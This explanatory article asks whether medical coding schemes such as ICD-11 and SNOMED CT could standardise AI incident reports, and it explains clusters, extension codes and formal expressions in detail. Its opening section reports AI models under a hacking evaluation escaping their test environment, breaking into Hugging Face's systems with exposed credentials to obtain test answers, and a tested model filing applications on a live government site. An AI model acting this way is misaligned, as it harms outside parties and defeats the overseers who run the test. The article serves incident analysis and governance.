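# Could medical-style coding give AI incident reports a shared vocabulary?

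## What does it mean to give a failure a code?

Medical coding replaces a written description of a patient's illness or injury with a standard identifier from a published list. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the best-known list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). A much larger vocabulary, SNOMED CT, covers the detailed notes in electronic health records. Hospitals and governments use the codes to count cases, find old records, pay bills and compare countries or decades.

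AI failure reports have no widely used equivalent. Companies, regulators and volunteer databases each use their own words and categories to describe AI incidents, which are events where an AI system plays a part in harm or, in some schemes, near harm. Several researchers have proposed using medicine's method for AI.

### One event, two reports

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. The notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), uses the vocabulary of a crime report, including "intrusion", "attacker" and "campaign". The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole operation, but that it did not know which model powered the agents. Hugging Face informed law enforcement.

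Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills internally, with their usual refusals reduced, when they escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. OpenAI called this a "security incident during model evaluation" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Hugging Face's chief executive said the same day that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

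| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of event was it? | An intrusion | A security incident during an evaluation |
| What acted? | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | Several OpenAI models, one of them unreleased |
| To what end? | Not stated | To get the solutions to a test |
| What did it reach? | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Test solutions in a production database |

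Suppose someone counts the AI systems that broke into other people's computers in 2026 by sorting reports according to what their writers called them. Hugging Face's notice would go under attacks by outsiders and OpenAI's under failures of testing, so a single event would be counted twice. Anyone trying to merge the two reports could do so only because of OpenAI's admission.

Some of this mismatch comes from ignorance. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have named the model under any scheme, but on a form with fixed questions it could at least have marked the model "unknown", and OpenAI could then have filled in the answer. The scope of the event is uncertain too. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other evaluations. Somebody has to make a rule for whether to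 count all this as one incident or several.

The number of such reports will probably grow. Companies still decide how, when and what to disclose (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*), but governments are pressing for change. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A duty to disclose would produce more reports, but not necessarily ones that can be counted together.

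### What a code adds to a written report

A code is a fixed identifier for one category or concept. In SNOMED CT, the number 22298006 stands for myocardial infarction, and *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology* lists "heart attack" and "MI" as synonyms under the same number. If three doctors use three different phrases, a search for the number will still find all three patients, and a clerk can count them without reading the notes. Because the number doesn't depend on language, a Spanish hospital's total can be compared with a Swedish one. Totals from different years can also be compared, provided the number's meaning hasn't changed. *Measuring diversity in medical reports based on categorized attributes* traces the origin of coding systems to the fact that a single disease often has many names.

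AI has that problem and also the reverse, where one name covers many failures. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that people use "hallucination" for several distinct failure modes and that even experts disagree about what it covers. A code helps only because it comes with a definition. When two companies report the same code, a reader can look up what each of them should have meant, which isn't possible when both just report a "hallucination".

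A code leaves out any detail that nobody thought to ask about in advance. For example, Hugging Face reported in its notice that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. That is arguably one of the more useful details in the notice, and a code for "intrusion" would omit it. Codes therefore work best as an index to the written account, which somebody still has to keep.

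### Why counting and describing pull apart

A *classification*, such as ICD, is a set of categories designed to count each case once. A *terminology*, such as SNOMED CT, is a set of defined concepts for recording in detail what somebody observed. According to *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, health systems use classifications mainly for statistics and payment, and terminologies to describe what goes into the patient's record.

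Counting each case once requires categories that cover every case without overlapping, which favours a limited number of broad ones. A system for recording detail needs a concept for each distinction clinicians need to make, and it does little harm if those concepts overlap. ICD is therefore much smaller than SNOMED CT. *Towards the Use of Standardized Terms in Clinical Case Studies* gives more than 14,000 codes for ICD-10, the previous revision, and over 340,000 concepts for SNOMED CT.

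*Coding of procedures documented by general practitioners in Swedish primary care* illustrates the difference between the two jobs by coding the same general practice records with SNOMED CT and with KVÅ, Sweden's national classification of procedures. SNOMED CT could express 399 of the procedures (95.7%) using 148 different concepts, and KVÅ could express 322 (77.2%) using 36 categories. The number of referrals coded was similar, 55 with KVÅ and 58 with SNOMED CT, but KVÅ put them all into one category, "Referral NOS" (not otherwise specified), while SNOMED CT distinguished 19 types of recipient. The KVÅ category gives the number of referrals directly, but finding out where patients were sent requires the SNOMED CT codes.

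Some procedures needed more than one concept in SNOMED CT, so the 399 procedures coded there produced 422 pairings of a procedure with a concept, while the 322 in KVÅ produced 323. Anyone who counts each SNOMED CT code as a separate procedure will overcount by about 6%. The error could easily be larger for AI incidents, because one report may describe several failures and several harms.

### Building a description from parts

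A patient trips over a loose rug at home and breaks her right hip. A coder could ask what kind of injury it is, which bone and side it affects, what caused it and where it happened. Each question with its own list of permitted answers is an *axis*. ICD-11 has many axes, and *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification* gives examples including severity, timing, infectious agent, side of the body and anatomy.

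The answers on an axis usually form a *hierarchy*, with narrow categories inside broader ones. This patient's break, between the two bony prominences at the top of the thigh bone, is an intertrochanteric fracture. That is a kind of femur fracture, which is a kind of hip or thigh injury. A hospital can count cases at any of these levels.

ICD-11 has a code for the fracture, NC72.30, which combines the kind of injury with its exact location. Putting several details into one code in advance is called *precoordination*. The code doesn't include the side or the rug, so the coder adds XK9K for "right" and links PA60, for an unintentional fall on the same level or from less than a metre. Joining codes at the time of coding is called *postcoordination*. ICD-11 has rules about which codes can stand alone and how the rest attach to them.

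If the record contains only "broken femur", the coder uses the *residual category* "unspecified", which is for cases that lack detail. The other residual category, "other specified", is for cases that the doctor described well but that fit nowhere else on the list. Separating the two helps the people who maintain the list, because many "unspecified" cases suggest poor records, whereas many "other specified" cases suggest that the list is out of date.

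Building codes from parts requires far fewer entries than listing a ready-made code for every combination. With ten fracture sites, three options for side (left, right or both) and twenty causes, a system would need 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 ready-made codes but only 10 + 3 + 20 = 33 parts. Adding another cause would take thirty more ready-made codes or one more part. But parts give the coder more decisions to make and sometimes two ways to record the same thing. In one such case, if a user builds a breast cancer diagnosis from "invasive carcinoma of breast" and "infiltrating duct carcinoma", WHO's coding software returns the single ready-made code that means both, 2C61.0.

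*Formal representation of complex SNOMED CT expressions* notes that ready-made terms are typical of medical classifications. ICD-10 consisted mostly of such terms, with limited exceptions such as paired codes for a disease and its manifestation in an organ. Building codes from parts, or postcoordination, became systematic in the ICD only with the eleventh revision; Mabon et al. (2021) call it "the new feature in ICD-11". Medicine's long record of coding is therefore mainly a record of ready-made codes, and gives less support to using multi-part codes for AI incidents.

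People use "multi-axial" for two different things. *Multi-axial coding* describes one case by an answer on each of several axes, such as fracture, right side and fall. But writers also call a hierarchy multi-axial when one concept in it has several parents, so that an intertrochanteric fracture comes under both "fractures" and "hip injuries". WHO calls this multiple parenting and covers it in a section of the *ICD-11 Reference Guide*. Confusing the two senses leads to wrong totals. Answers on separate axes go into separate tables, but a concept with two parents is counted twice if someone adds the parents' totals. Comparing two companies' incident reports mainly requires multi-axial coding.

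### Cause, failure, harm and near miss

A broken hip, the fall that broke it and the loose rug that caused the fall are different things, and ICD-11 gives the injury and the fall separate codes. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the equivalents. In the Hugging Face case, the *harm* was the exposure of data and credentials and the work of rebuilding machines. The *failure mode*, how the system went wrong, was that models under test left their environment and took the answers. The *cause*, why they did so, may be the reduced refusals, the design of the test, a software flaw that gave them a way out, or something in their training. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as that flaw before the test began. A *near miss* is an event that could have done harm but happened not to. Anthropic's visa applications look like one, since the State Department processed none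 of them.

The boundary between failure modes is less clear. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a practical test, in which two incidents share a mode if the same concrete mechanism would detect or prevent both. By this test, the break-in and the visa applications could be one mode or two, depending on which mechanism one considers. An alarm on unexpected traffic out of a test environment might have caught both, but repairing the software flaw would have stopped only the break-in.

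The word "incident" is no more settled. Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, explained the choice of word in a talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). "Accidents" and "failures" left out intended harms, "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific. Aviation supplied a model, but it distinguishes incidents from accidents. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case where the risk of an accident rises substantially, such as a small fire that the crew quickly puts out.

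The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws the line elsewhere. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
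- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls potential dangers "AI hazards", so the extinguished fire is an incident in aviation, but its AI counterpart would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as harm, so the visa applications would probably count in its total but not in the OECD's total of incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that laws and repositories generally are split in the same way.

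### The medical parallel and the case against it

The idea of treating AI failures the way medicine treats disorders has been in print since at least 2018, when *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* called for catalogues of AI disorders modelled on the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* presents a prototype of such a catalogue, with 45 disorders in nine chapters, and gives each disorder a code and diagnostic criteria. It asks AI researchers to use these codes when they report anomalies. According to its limitations section, the compilers drafted the list with the help of language models and without expert consensus, and had not yet measured whether different people would reach the same diagnosis.

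*Model Medicine* (2026) later proposed a classification of model conditions analogous to the ICD and DSM, and *M-CARE* (2026) published 20 clinical-style case reports, grouped by mechanism rather than symptom. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) borrows from the meetings where hospital doctors review cases that went badly. It comes closest to coding on several axes, because it separates a failure's trigger, its mechanism, its effect on the patient's care and the corrective action.

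Most of these proposals diagnose the model. An incident report describes an event, so it is more like the record of a fall than of a disease, and it may be useful without a diagnosis. That suggests a more modest claim than the one about AI diseases: if developers chose answers to the same questions from the same lists, their reports would become comparable, even where they disagreed about what had gone wrong inside the model. Hugging Face and OpenAI could have disagreed about the cause and still recorded the same target, kind of access and type of actor.

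The opposing claim is that AI failures are not distinct or stable enough for such lists. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents into 12 failure modes but has to allow more than one per incident. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and complete without becoming too broad to be informative. They also point out that a scheme based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Human anatomy, by contrast, has not changed since the first edition of the ICD. If AI's failure modes overlap and change with each generation of models, two companies could use the same code for different kinds of failure.

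## How does ICD-11 build one code from several axes?

Disease categories overlap too. Colon cancer, for example, is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system. WHO therefore keeps two layers in ICD-11, a large network whose entries can overlap and a shorter list of mutually exclusive categories.

### The network and the list

WHO calls the network the *Foundation*. It holds everything ICD-11 can refer to, including diseases, injuries, symptoms and external causes such as falls. An entry can be as broad as "injury of the arm" or as narrow as "laceration of the skin of the thumb". It can also have several parents, as colon cancer does.

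WHO draws lists from the Foundation for different purposes. The main one, for Mortality and Morbidity Statistics (MMS), is what people usually mean by "ICD-11". Every category on it has exactly one parent, and no two categories overlap. Colon cancer, for example, gets its code in the cancer chapter, and the digestive chapter only shows a cross-reference.

These boundaries are partly conventional. Under WHO's rules, a condition that could reasonably go in two places stays where earlier editions put it. Eye injuries, for example, stayed with other injuries despite a proposal to move them to the chapter on eyes. The categories are mutually exclusive because WHO made them so, not because diseases are naturally separate, which weakens the argument that AI failures overlap too much to classify. But WHO had about 150 years of earlier editions to fall back on when it was unsure, and an AI list would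 have no such precedent.

The list's main chapters have about 15,000 coded entries, while the index has more than 120,000 clinical terms, so many terms share a code. To decide whether a condition gets its own category, WHO considers how often it appears, the clinical evidence for it, whether earlier editions gave it one, and the need to keep the list short. Each Foundation entry has its own web identifier, so a hospital can record exactly which rare disease a patient has, even if the statistics group it with several others.

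### The hip fracture, code by code

The code for the hip fracture from the loose rug can include more than the bone, the side and the fall. Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, give it in full. In their version the break is transverse (straight across the bone) and closed (the bone hasn't pierced the skin):

NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266

| Code | Kind of code | Meaning |
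|---|---|---|
| NC72.30 | Stem | Intertrochanteric fracture of the femur |
| XK9K | Extension | Right |
| XJ5V7 | Extension | Transverse fracture |
| XJ44E | Extension | Closed fracture |
| PA60 | Stem | Unintentional fall on the same level or from less than a metre |
| XE3WK | Extension | Rug, mat or loose carpet |
| XE266 | Extension | Home |

Coders call the whole string a *cluster*. They build it in four steps:

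1. Choose a *stem code*, which is a code that can stand alone, for the injury. The N in NC72.30 shows that it comes from the chapter on injuries.
2. Attach *extension codes* for the side and type of fracture, each with an ampersand (&). Extension codes start with X, only add detail, and can never come first.
3. Add a forward slash (/) and a second stem code for the fall. The P in PA60 stands for the chapter on external causes.
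4. Attach extension codes for the rug and the home, again with ampersands.

An extension code describes the stem code it follows, so its position matters. WHO gives the example of a left inguinal hernia with an acute obstruction, DD51&XK8G/ME24.2&XT5R. The last code means "acute" and describes the obstruction because it comes after the slash. If it came before the slash, it would describe the hernia instead.

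ICD-11 improves on ICD-10 by letting the reader see which codes belong together. *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification* describes an invented patient who gets a wound infection from drug-resistant bacteria after an operation on an aortic aneurysm. In ICD-10 this patient has five separate codes, for the aneurysm, a heart condition, the infection, the bacterium and its resistance. In ICD-11 the patient has three clusters of codes, and the infection cluster also includes the resistant bacterium and the operation.

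The same example shows how easily codes can end up in the wrong order. *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification* puts the side and site of the infection at the end of the cluster, after a stem code for how the operation did harm. A person can still tell that they describe the infection, but a program that followed WHO's rule would attach them to the wrong stem code.

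Only stem codes have to be mutually exclusive, so extension codes can overlap. In WHO's example of a heart attack, one extension code gives the affected wall of the heart and another gives the blocked artery, and both are places in the same heart. This arrangement could also help with AI incidents, where overlapping descriptions of a failure could go into extension codes as long as nobody adds their totals together.

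Extension codes are also optional. WHO's *Clinician Documentation Hub* advises adding them where clinical detail matters and leaving them out where the stem code is enough. One hospital can therefore send only NC72.30 and another the whole cluster, and each record will count as one hip fracture. But a missing extension code is ambiguous. If a cluster lacks XJ44E, the fracture may have been open, or the coder may not have recorded that it was closed, so a count of XJ44E gives only the minimum number of closed fractures.

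WHO requires a separate cluster for each distinct condition, so one event can be counted more than once. Suppose a pedestrian falls on an uneven pavement and gets both a concussion and a broken forearm. The coder writes two clusters, and both include PA60, the code for the fall, so counting PA60 would give two falls. This may not matter much to hospitals, which mostly want to count patients and conditions, but people tracking AI incidents usually need to count events. An AI scheme that copied ICD-11's clusters would also need an incident number to show which clusters came from the same event.

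The order of the stem codes depends on what people want to count, because some statistics keep only one code per case. When a patient with type 2 diabetes dies in a diabetic coma, the diabetes comes first (5A11/5A23) because death statistics record the underlying cause. When a hospital admits a patient with the same conditions, the coma comes first (5A23/5A11) because it is the reason for admission.

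### Required links, optional links and duplicates

WHO's coding software offers the coder a set of possible links for many stem codes. Links to other stem codes have three labels:

- *Has causing condition* is mandatory if the cause is known. A coder who records chronic kidney failure due to type 2 diabetes must add the diabetes, which gives GB61.Z/5A11. If nobody knows the cause, the first code can stand alone.
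- *Has manifestation* is optional. A coder who records an ulcer of the oesophagus can add that it is bleeding.
- *Associated with* can be either, and doesn't necessarily mean that one thing caused the other. The link from an injury to a fall has this label and is optional, so a hospital can leave out the rug altogether.

All three links appear in the cluster as the same slash. A reader has to work out from the codes whether the slash means "caused by", "showing itself as" or only "together with". An AI incident code would be better if it labeled the link, because people often disagree about which link applies.

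Coders can't link two conditions just because one patient has both. If a patient with type 2 diabetes comes in for a cataract operation, and the doctor hasn't linked the cataract to the diabetes, the coder reports them separately. If the doctor writes "diabetic cataract", the coder has to link them.

The software doesn't offer every link a coder might need. In 2022 the stem code for unspecified deafness had no axis for severity, so a coder with a profoundly deaf patient had to add "profound" by hand. Users can propose a missing axis to WHO, which can publish such changes every year.

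Coders can also combine codes in ways that duplicate a ready-made code, as with the breast cancer diagnosis, but WHO forbids this. A fracture of the shaft of the ulna, one of the two forearm bones, has the ready-made code NC32.2. A coder could also express it as an unspecified forearm fracture, NC32.Z, plus an extension code for the shaft of the ulna. If some hospitals did that, a search for NC32.2 would miss their patients.

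*Sanctioning rules* are meant to prevent such duplicates. They are large look-up tables that pair each ready-made code with the combinations that mean the same thing. If a coder tries to add the shaft of the ulna to NC32.Z, the software changes the stem code to NC32.2. Statisticians can also use the tables to replace duplicates in existing records. Both uses work only for combinations already in the tables.

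In 2022, Mabon and colleagues found that coders could record diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from high blood sugar, in two ways. The condition has its own code, 9B71.0Z, to which the coder must add the type of diabetes, so the correct cluster for type 2 is 9B71.0Z/5A11. But depending on how they searched, coders could also start from "Retinopathy, unspecified" and get 9B71.Z/5A11, and there was no rule to warn them. Anyone who then counted cases of diabetic retinopathy by 9B71.0Z would miss the patients coded the other way.

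It isn't clear whether WHO has fixed this. Its guide gives 9B71.0Z/5A11 as the correct cluster. According to *9B71.0 Diabetic retinopathy*, an entry on the commercial look-up site Find-A-Code, the 2026-01 release requires a causing condition for this code. However, the site's *9B71 Retinopathy* entry still lists "Retinopathy, unspecified" as a separate category in that release, and shows no rule against linking it to diabetes. WHO's guide may lead coders to make the mistake, since its example of a mandatory link is simply "retinopathy" with diabetes as the causing condition.

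Bangladesh's health directorate, DGHS, requires software vendors to send every cluster through an automatic validator. The sample output in DGHS's *Bangladesh Core FHIR Implementation Guide* marks each extension code as valid or not for its axis, which should catch a code on the wrong axis. But 9B71.Z and 5A11 are both valid codes, so only a rule about the pair would catch the duplicate. Designers of an AI incident code would also need such rules if they offered both ready-made codes and parts. They could avoid many of them by offering only parts, but common incidents would then need longer codes.

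### Harm caused by health care

The closest medical counterpart to an AI incident code is ICD-11's method for recording harm that health care itself causes, such as an overdose or a slipped implant. Southern, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events*, explain that ICD-10 had no systematic way to link such an event to its consequences. In ICD-11 the coder builds a cluster from three parts:

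- the *harm*, or what happened to the patient's health
- the *cause*, or what did the harm
- the *mode*, or how it did so

Suppose a hospital admits a patient to stabilise their diabetes. Somebody mistakenly prescribes three times the usual dose of an antidiabetic drug, the patient receives it, and their blood sugar drops too low. Southern and colleagues code this as 5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0. The harm is 5A21, low blood sugar in a person with diabetes. The cause is PL00, a drug or similar substance in therapeutic use, and XM8S35 identifies it as an antidiabetic. The mode is PL13.0, overdose.

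WHO's guide now gives the first code as 5A21.Z, where the Z stands for "unspecified". The meaning is the same, but a program searching for the exact string from 2022 would miss the newer version, so it is safer to search for the parts.

The harm can come from almost any chapter on diseases, symptoms or injuries. The cause has to belong to one of four classes, and each class has its own list of modes:

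| Class of cause | Codes for the cause | Some of the modes |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | PL00, plus an extension code for the drug | Overdose; incorrect substance; drug interaction; harm despite a correct dose |
| Procedures | PK80 to PK8Z | Cut, puncture or tear; object left in the body; wrong site or side |
| Devices | PK90 to PK9C | Functional failure; dislodgement; operator error; operator error combined with device failure |
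| Other | PL10 | Incorrect diagnosis; delayed treatment; fall; problem with clinical software |

Several of these modes would suit AI incidents. "Harm despite a correct dose" applies when a patient takes a malaria drug exactly as prescribed and has hallucinations, so harm can be coded even if nobody made a mistake. An AI system can also do harm while working as its developer intended. The mode that combines operator error with device failure is a precedent for coding incidents where the user and the system are both partly at fault.

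In ICD-11's model, "cause" means the source of the harm, such as the drug, not the reason things went wrong. In the overdose example, the code doesn't record why somebody prescribed the wrong dose. WHO gives another example in which a patient falls out of bed and breaks a hip because a nurse forgot to put up the bedrails. The bedrails are in the notes, but the cluster contains only the fracture, "other health care related causes" and "fall in health care".

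Leaving out the explanation makes the code less useful to anyone who wants to prevent the next fall, but it lets hospitals that disagree about the explanation code an event the same way. An AI incident code could likewise record the harm, the system that caused it and the failure mode, and leave the explanation to a separate axis.

The lists of modes have residual categories too. If a patient bleeds after surgery on a broken hip and the notes don't record how the operation led to the bleeding, the coder uses PL11.Z, "unspecified mode". For a urinary infection from a catheter, the coder uses "other specified", because none of the listed device modes leads to infection. WHO's examples always include a code for the mode, even when it is one of these two residual codes.

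Coders could already use one mode, PL14.8 ("Problem associated with clinical software"), for some AI incidents in hospitals. But it covers every problem with such software, so a wrong recommendation, a crash and a lost record would presumably all get the same code.

Coders also have to choose between it and other modes. Suppose an AI tool, rather than a person, had recommended the triple dose. A coder who treats the drug as the cause will choose "overdose" as the mode and leave out the software, while one who treats the software as the problem will choose PL10 and PL14.8 and leave out the drug. WHO's worked examples all have one cause and one mode, so they don't show how to code a chain of two failures. AI incidents often involve such chains, so a scheme for coding them would need either a rule about which failure to code or room for more than one.

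### When nobody has documented a cause, or nobody is hurt

Coders can use the three-part model only if the patient's record documents a causal link between the care and the harm. Eastwood, Khair and Southern (2022), in *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, turn this into three questions, which their team worked out during a trial on 3,011 hospital records:

- Did the patient experience an event or develop a condition in the context of health care?
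- Does the record document a causal link to a drug, device, procedure or other aspect of care?
- Did the patient actually suffer injury or harm as a result?

The model applies if all three answers are yes. Suppose instead that a patient develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on the third day after a knee replacement. The operation may have caused it, but nobody has documented that it did. The coder records the condition and its timing as BC81.3&XT5R&XY69&XY7V, which means atrial fibrillation that was acute, developed after admission and was postoperative. The codes don't attribute the condition to the operation, but they record the timing, so researchers can still check whether atrial fibrillation is more common after some operations than others.

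Coders mostly go by whether the clinician's wording asserts a cause, which is a much easier standard to meet than proof. WHO's guide sorts common phrases into groups. "Due to", "caused by" and "led to" strongly suggest a causal link. "Associated with" and "accompanied by" are unclear, so the coder should ask the clinician or look for other evidence. "After", "during" and "following" give only the timing. Even "possibly secondary to" may be enough, at the coder's discretion, because the clinician is at least inferring a cause.

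Coding still requires some judgement. Eastwood and colleagues apply the model to a patient whose liver was cut "during removal of the gallbladder". They take that phrase as evidence of a causal link, although "during" is on WHO's list of words that don't imply one. Their conclusion is surely right. WHO makes an exception where the circumstances leave no doubt, as with loose screws or a surgical wound that reopens, and a cut made in an operation seems to be the same kind of case. But the coder needs knowledge of surgery to recognise this, because the wording alone would give the wrong answer.

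Relying on the wording also lets whoever writes the record influence the code. Two patients with the same complication will get different codes if one doctor writes "after surgery" and the other "due to surgery". Hospitals have an obvious reason to prefer "after", and so would an AI company describing its own incident. A rule like WHO's would at least make the choice visible, since the company would have to either assert a causal link or leave it out, but the choice could still be wrong.

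Events that do no harm have separate codes in another chapter. Eastwood and colleagues describe a man who took two cholesterol drugs for two weeks without realising they were the generic and brand-name versions of the same drug. His blood tests were normal and he had no symptoms, so the code is QA70, "Overdose of a substance without injury or harm". The code for a fall in hospital that doesn't hurt the patient is QA8E. An event counts as harmful if, for example, the patient needed treatment, a longer hospital stay or a visit to a specialist because of it.

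As a result, the same mistake gets a different code depending on its outcome. An overdose is coded PL13.0 if it harms the patient and QA70 if it doesn't, so counting all overdoses requires both codes. WHO sorted the harmless events into the same four classes as the harmful ones, so analysts can combine the two sets or keep them separate. AI incident collections could likewise sort near misses into the same classes as harmful incidents. Analysts could then use one set of records to get totals under both the OECD's definition and the AI Incident Database's.

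## How does SNOMED CT derive meaning from the parts of a term?

WHO's sanctioning rules catch a duplicate only if somebody has already put the matching codes in a table. In SNOMED CT, by contrast, many concepts have definitions in formal logic, so a program can work out that two descriptions mean the same thing even if nobody has compared them. SNOMED's developers added this logic only in 2000. For 35 years before that, people combined its terms with few rules, and their difficulties are a good guide to what a system needs before coders can build descriptions from parts.

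### Four lists for pathologists

SNOMED grew out of the Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology (SNOP), which the College of American Pathologists developed in 1965, according to Cornet and de Keizer (2008), in *Forty years of SNOMED*. Pathologists study diseased tissue, and SNOP gave them four lists of terms:

- *topography*, the place in the body, such as the lung
- *morphology*, the change in the tissue's structure, such as inflammation
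- *etiology*, the cause, such as a bacterium
- *function*, a normal or disturbed activity of the body, such as fever

SNOP was only a set of lists, and a pathologist could describe a finding by picking a term from each list that applied. According to *Comments on the Use of the Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology*, it was not a diagnostic code, and users had to specify the coding structure themselves.

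In 1974 the College extended the method to the rest of medicine with the Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine, or SNOMED, which also had axes for diseases and procedures. Nowlan (1993), in *Structured Methods of Information Management for Medical Records*, gives an example that uses four of the axes:

lung + granuloma + M. tuberculosis + fever

A doctor will read this as a granuloma (a small lump of inflamed tissue) in the lung, caused by the tuberculosis bacterium, together with fever. But the code doesn't contain the words "in", "caused by" or "together with", and Nowlan points out that the published lists didn't state these links anywhere. Doctors can supply them from their training, but a computer has no information from which to infer them.

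Knowing which axis a term comes from doesn't settle how it relates to the other terms either. Fever is a symptom in Nowlan's example. "Postoperative state" came from the same axis, but it was the cause in SNOMED's entry for postoperative oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet after an operation. Nowlan found the disease axis ambiguous too. If a coder added "tuberculosis" to the lung, the bacterium and the fever, it could be either another part of the description or a name for the whole description.

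### Nonsense and duplicates

The first edition of SNOMED had 39,377 concepts on six axes, and its introduction put the number of possible combinations at 6.7 × 10²². Most of these would be medical nonsense. Nowlan gives an example that SNOMED had no rule against, built from four genuine entries: colon + fracture + donkey + emotional state. Read like the tuberculosis example, it describes a fracture in the colon caused by a donkey, together with an emotional state.

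Nonsense of this kind is easy to spot, and doctors have no reason to record it. Duplicates are a bigger problem, because they come from coders who are doing their job correctly. Cimino (1995), in *Coding Systems in Health Care*, gives three correct ways to code acute appendicitis in the SNOMED of the time:

- the single disease term "acute appendicitis"
- the modifier "acute" and the disease term "appendicitis"
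- the modifier "acute", the morphology term "inflammation" and the topography term "vermiform appendix"

*Healthcare terminologies and classification systems* (Coiera, 2003) gives the code for the single term as D5-46210 and lists similar alternatives to it. A search for D5-46210 would miss patients coded in either of the other ways. Cimino concludes that SNOMED was "too expressive". It had few rules for combining terms and no formal way to tell that two combinations meant the same thing.

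SNOMED did list the parts of many diseases beside their codes, which might seem to solve the problem. But the entries for pneumonia, which Cimino reproduces, are inconsistent:

| Disease | Parts beside its code |
|---|---|
| Pneumococcal pneumonia | Lung, inflammation, a bacterium |
| Salmonella pneumonia | Lung, a bacterium |
| Pneumonia in anthrax | Lung, inflammation |
| Pneumonia in whooping cough | Lung, inflammation |

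A search of these parts for inflammation of the lung would miss salmonella pneumonia. A program that compared the parts would also classify the pneumonias of anthrax and whooping cough as the same disease, because neither entry includes the bacterium. A list of parts can therefore be correct but too incomplete to identify the disease.

Cimino writes that SNOMED's developers had started work on a remedy, formally defining terms using other terms. For example, the system might define "acute appendicitis" as "acute" plus "appendicitis", and "appendicitis" as "inflammation" plus "vermiform appendix". A program can then replace each term with its definition until all three ways of coding the disease yield the same three parts.

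### Concepts, links and attributes

The College applied this remedy in SNOMED RT, released in 2000. It then merged SNOMED RT with a British vocabulary, Clinical Terms Version 3, to make SNOMED CT, released in 2002.

SNOMED CT consists of numbered concepts and the links between them. An *"is a" link* connects a concept to a broader one, so a fracture of the tibia (the shin bone) "is a" fracture of bone. An *attribute* is a named link to another concept that describes a feature of the first, such as "finding site" for the location of a disease or "associated morphology" for the change in the tissue. Attributes supply the words that were missing from the old codes. In SNOMED RT's entry for postoperative oesophagitis, for example, a named link identifies "postoperative state" as the cause.

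A program can rely on "is a" links only if they always mean the same thing. The numbering of the old SNOMED mixed different relationships. Nowlan shows that it put both "flat bone" and "periosteum", the membrane around a bone, under "bone", although a flat bone is a kind of bone and the periosteum is part of one.

Doctors sometimes do want a search for a whole to include its parts, however. A search for femur fractures should find a fracture of the neck of the femur, even though the neck is not a kind of femur. SNOMED CT does this with concepts such as "femur structure", which cover the whole bone and any part of it. Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues (2008), in *SNOMED reaching its adolescence*, explain that femur fractures have "femur structure" as their site, so a program can classify a fracture of the neck as a femur fracture. They also complain that SNOMED CT used such concepts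 unsystematically and often gave them misleading names.

SNOMED International, which now owns and maintains SNOMED CT, sets out the rules for each attribute in *SNOMED CT Expressions*. An attribute's *domain* is the set of concepts it can describe, and its *range* is the set of values it can take. For instance, a finding site has to be an anatomical structure, so a coder can't enter "fever" as a site.

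These rules alone wouldn't stop anyone from recording Nowlan's broken colon. The colon is an anatomical structure and a fracture is an abnormal change in structure, so each value is allowed for its own attribute. SNOMED CT would need a rule about the pair to exclude it. Nowlan proposed a system with such rules. For example, "fractures occur in bones" would allow a fracture of the humerus but not of the eyebrow. Coiera found that early releases of SNOMED CT checked the type of each value but had no explicit controls on combinations.

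### A broken tibia, symbol by symbol

SNOMED CT has a ready-made concept for fracture of the tibia, with the number 31978002. A coder could also build the same meaning from parts:

```
64572001 |Disease| :
  { 363698007 |Finding site| = 12611008 |Bone structure of tibia| ,
    116676008 |Associated morphology| = 72704001 |Fracture| }
```

In words, this is a disease whose site is the tibia and whose change in structure is a fracture. SNOMED International calls such a string an *expression*. The symbols work as follows:

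- Each number identifies a concept. Attributes are concepts too, so they have their own numbers.
- The words between upright bars are there for human readers, and a coder can leave them out.
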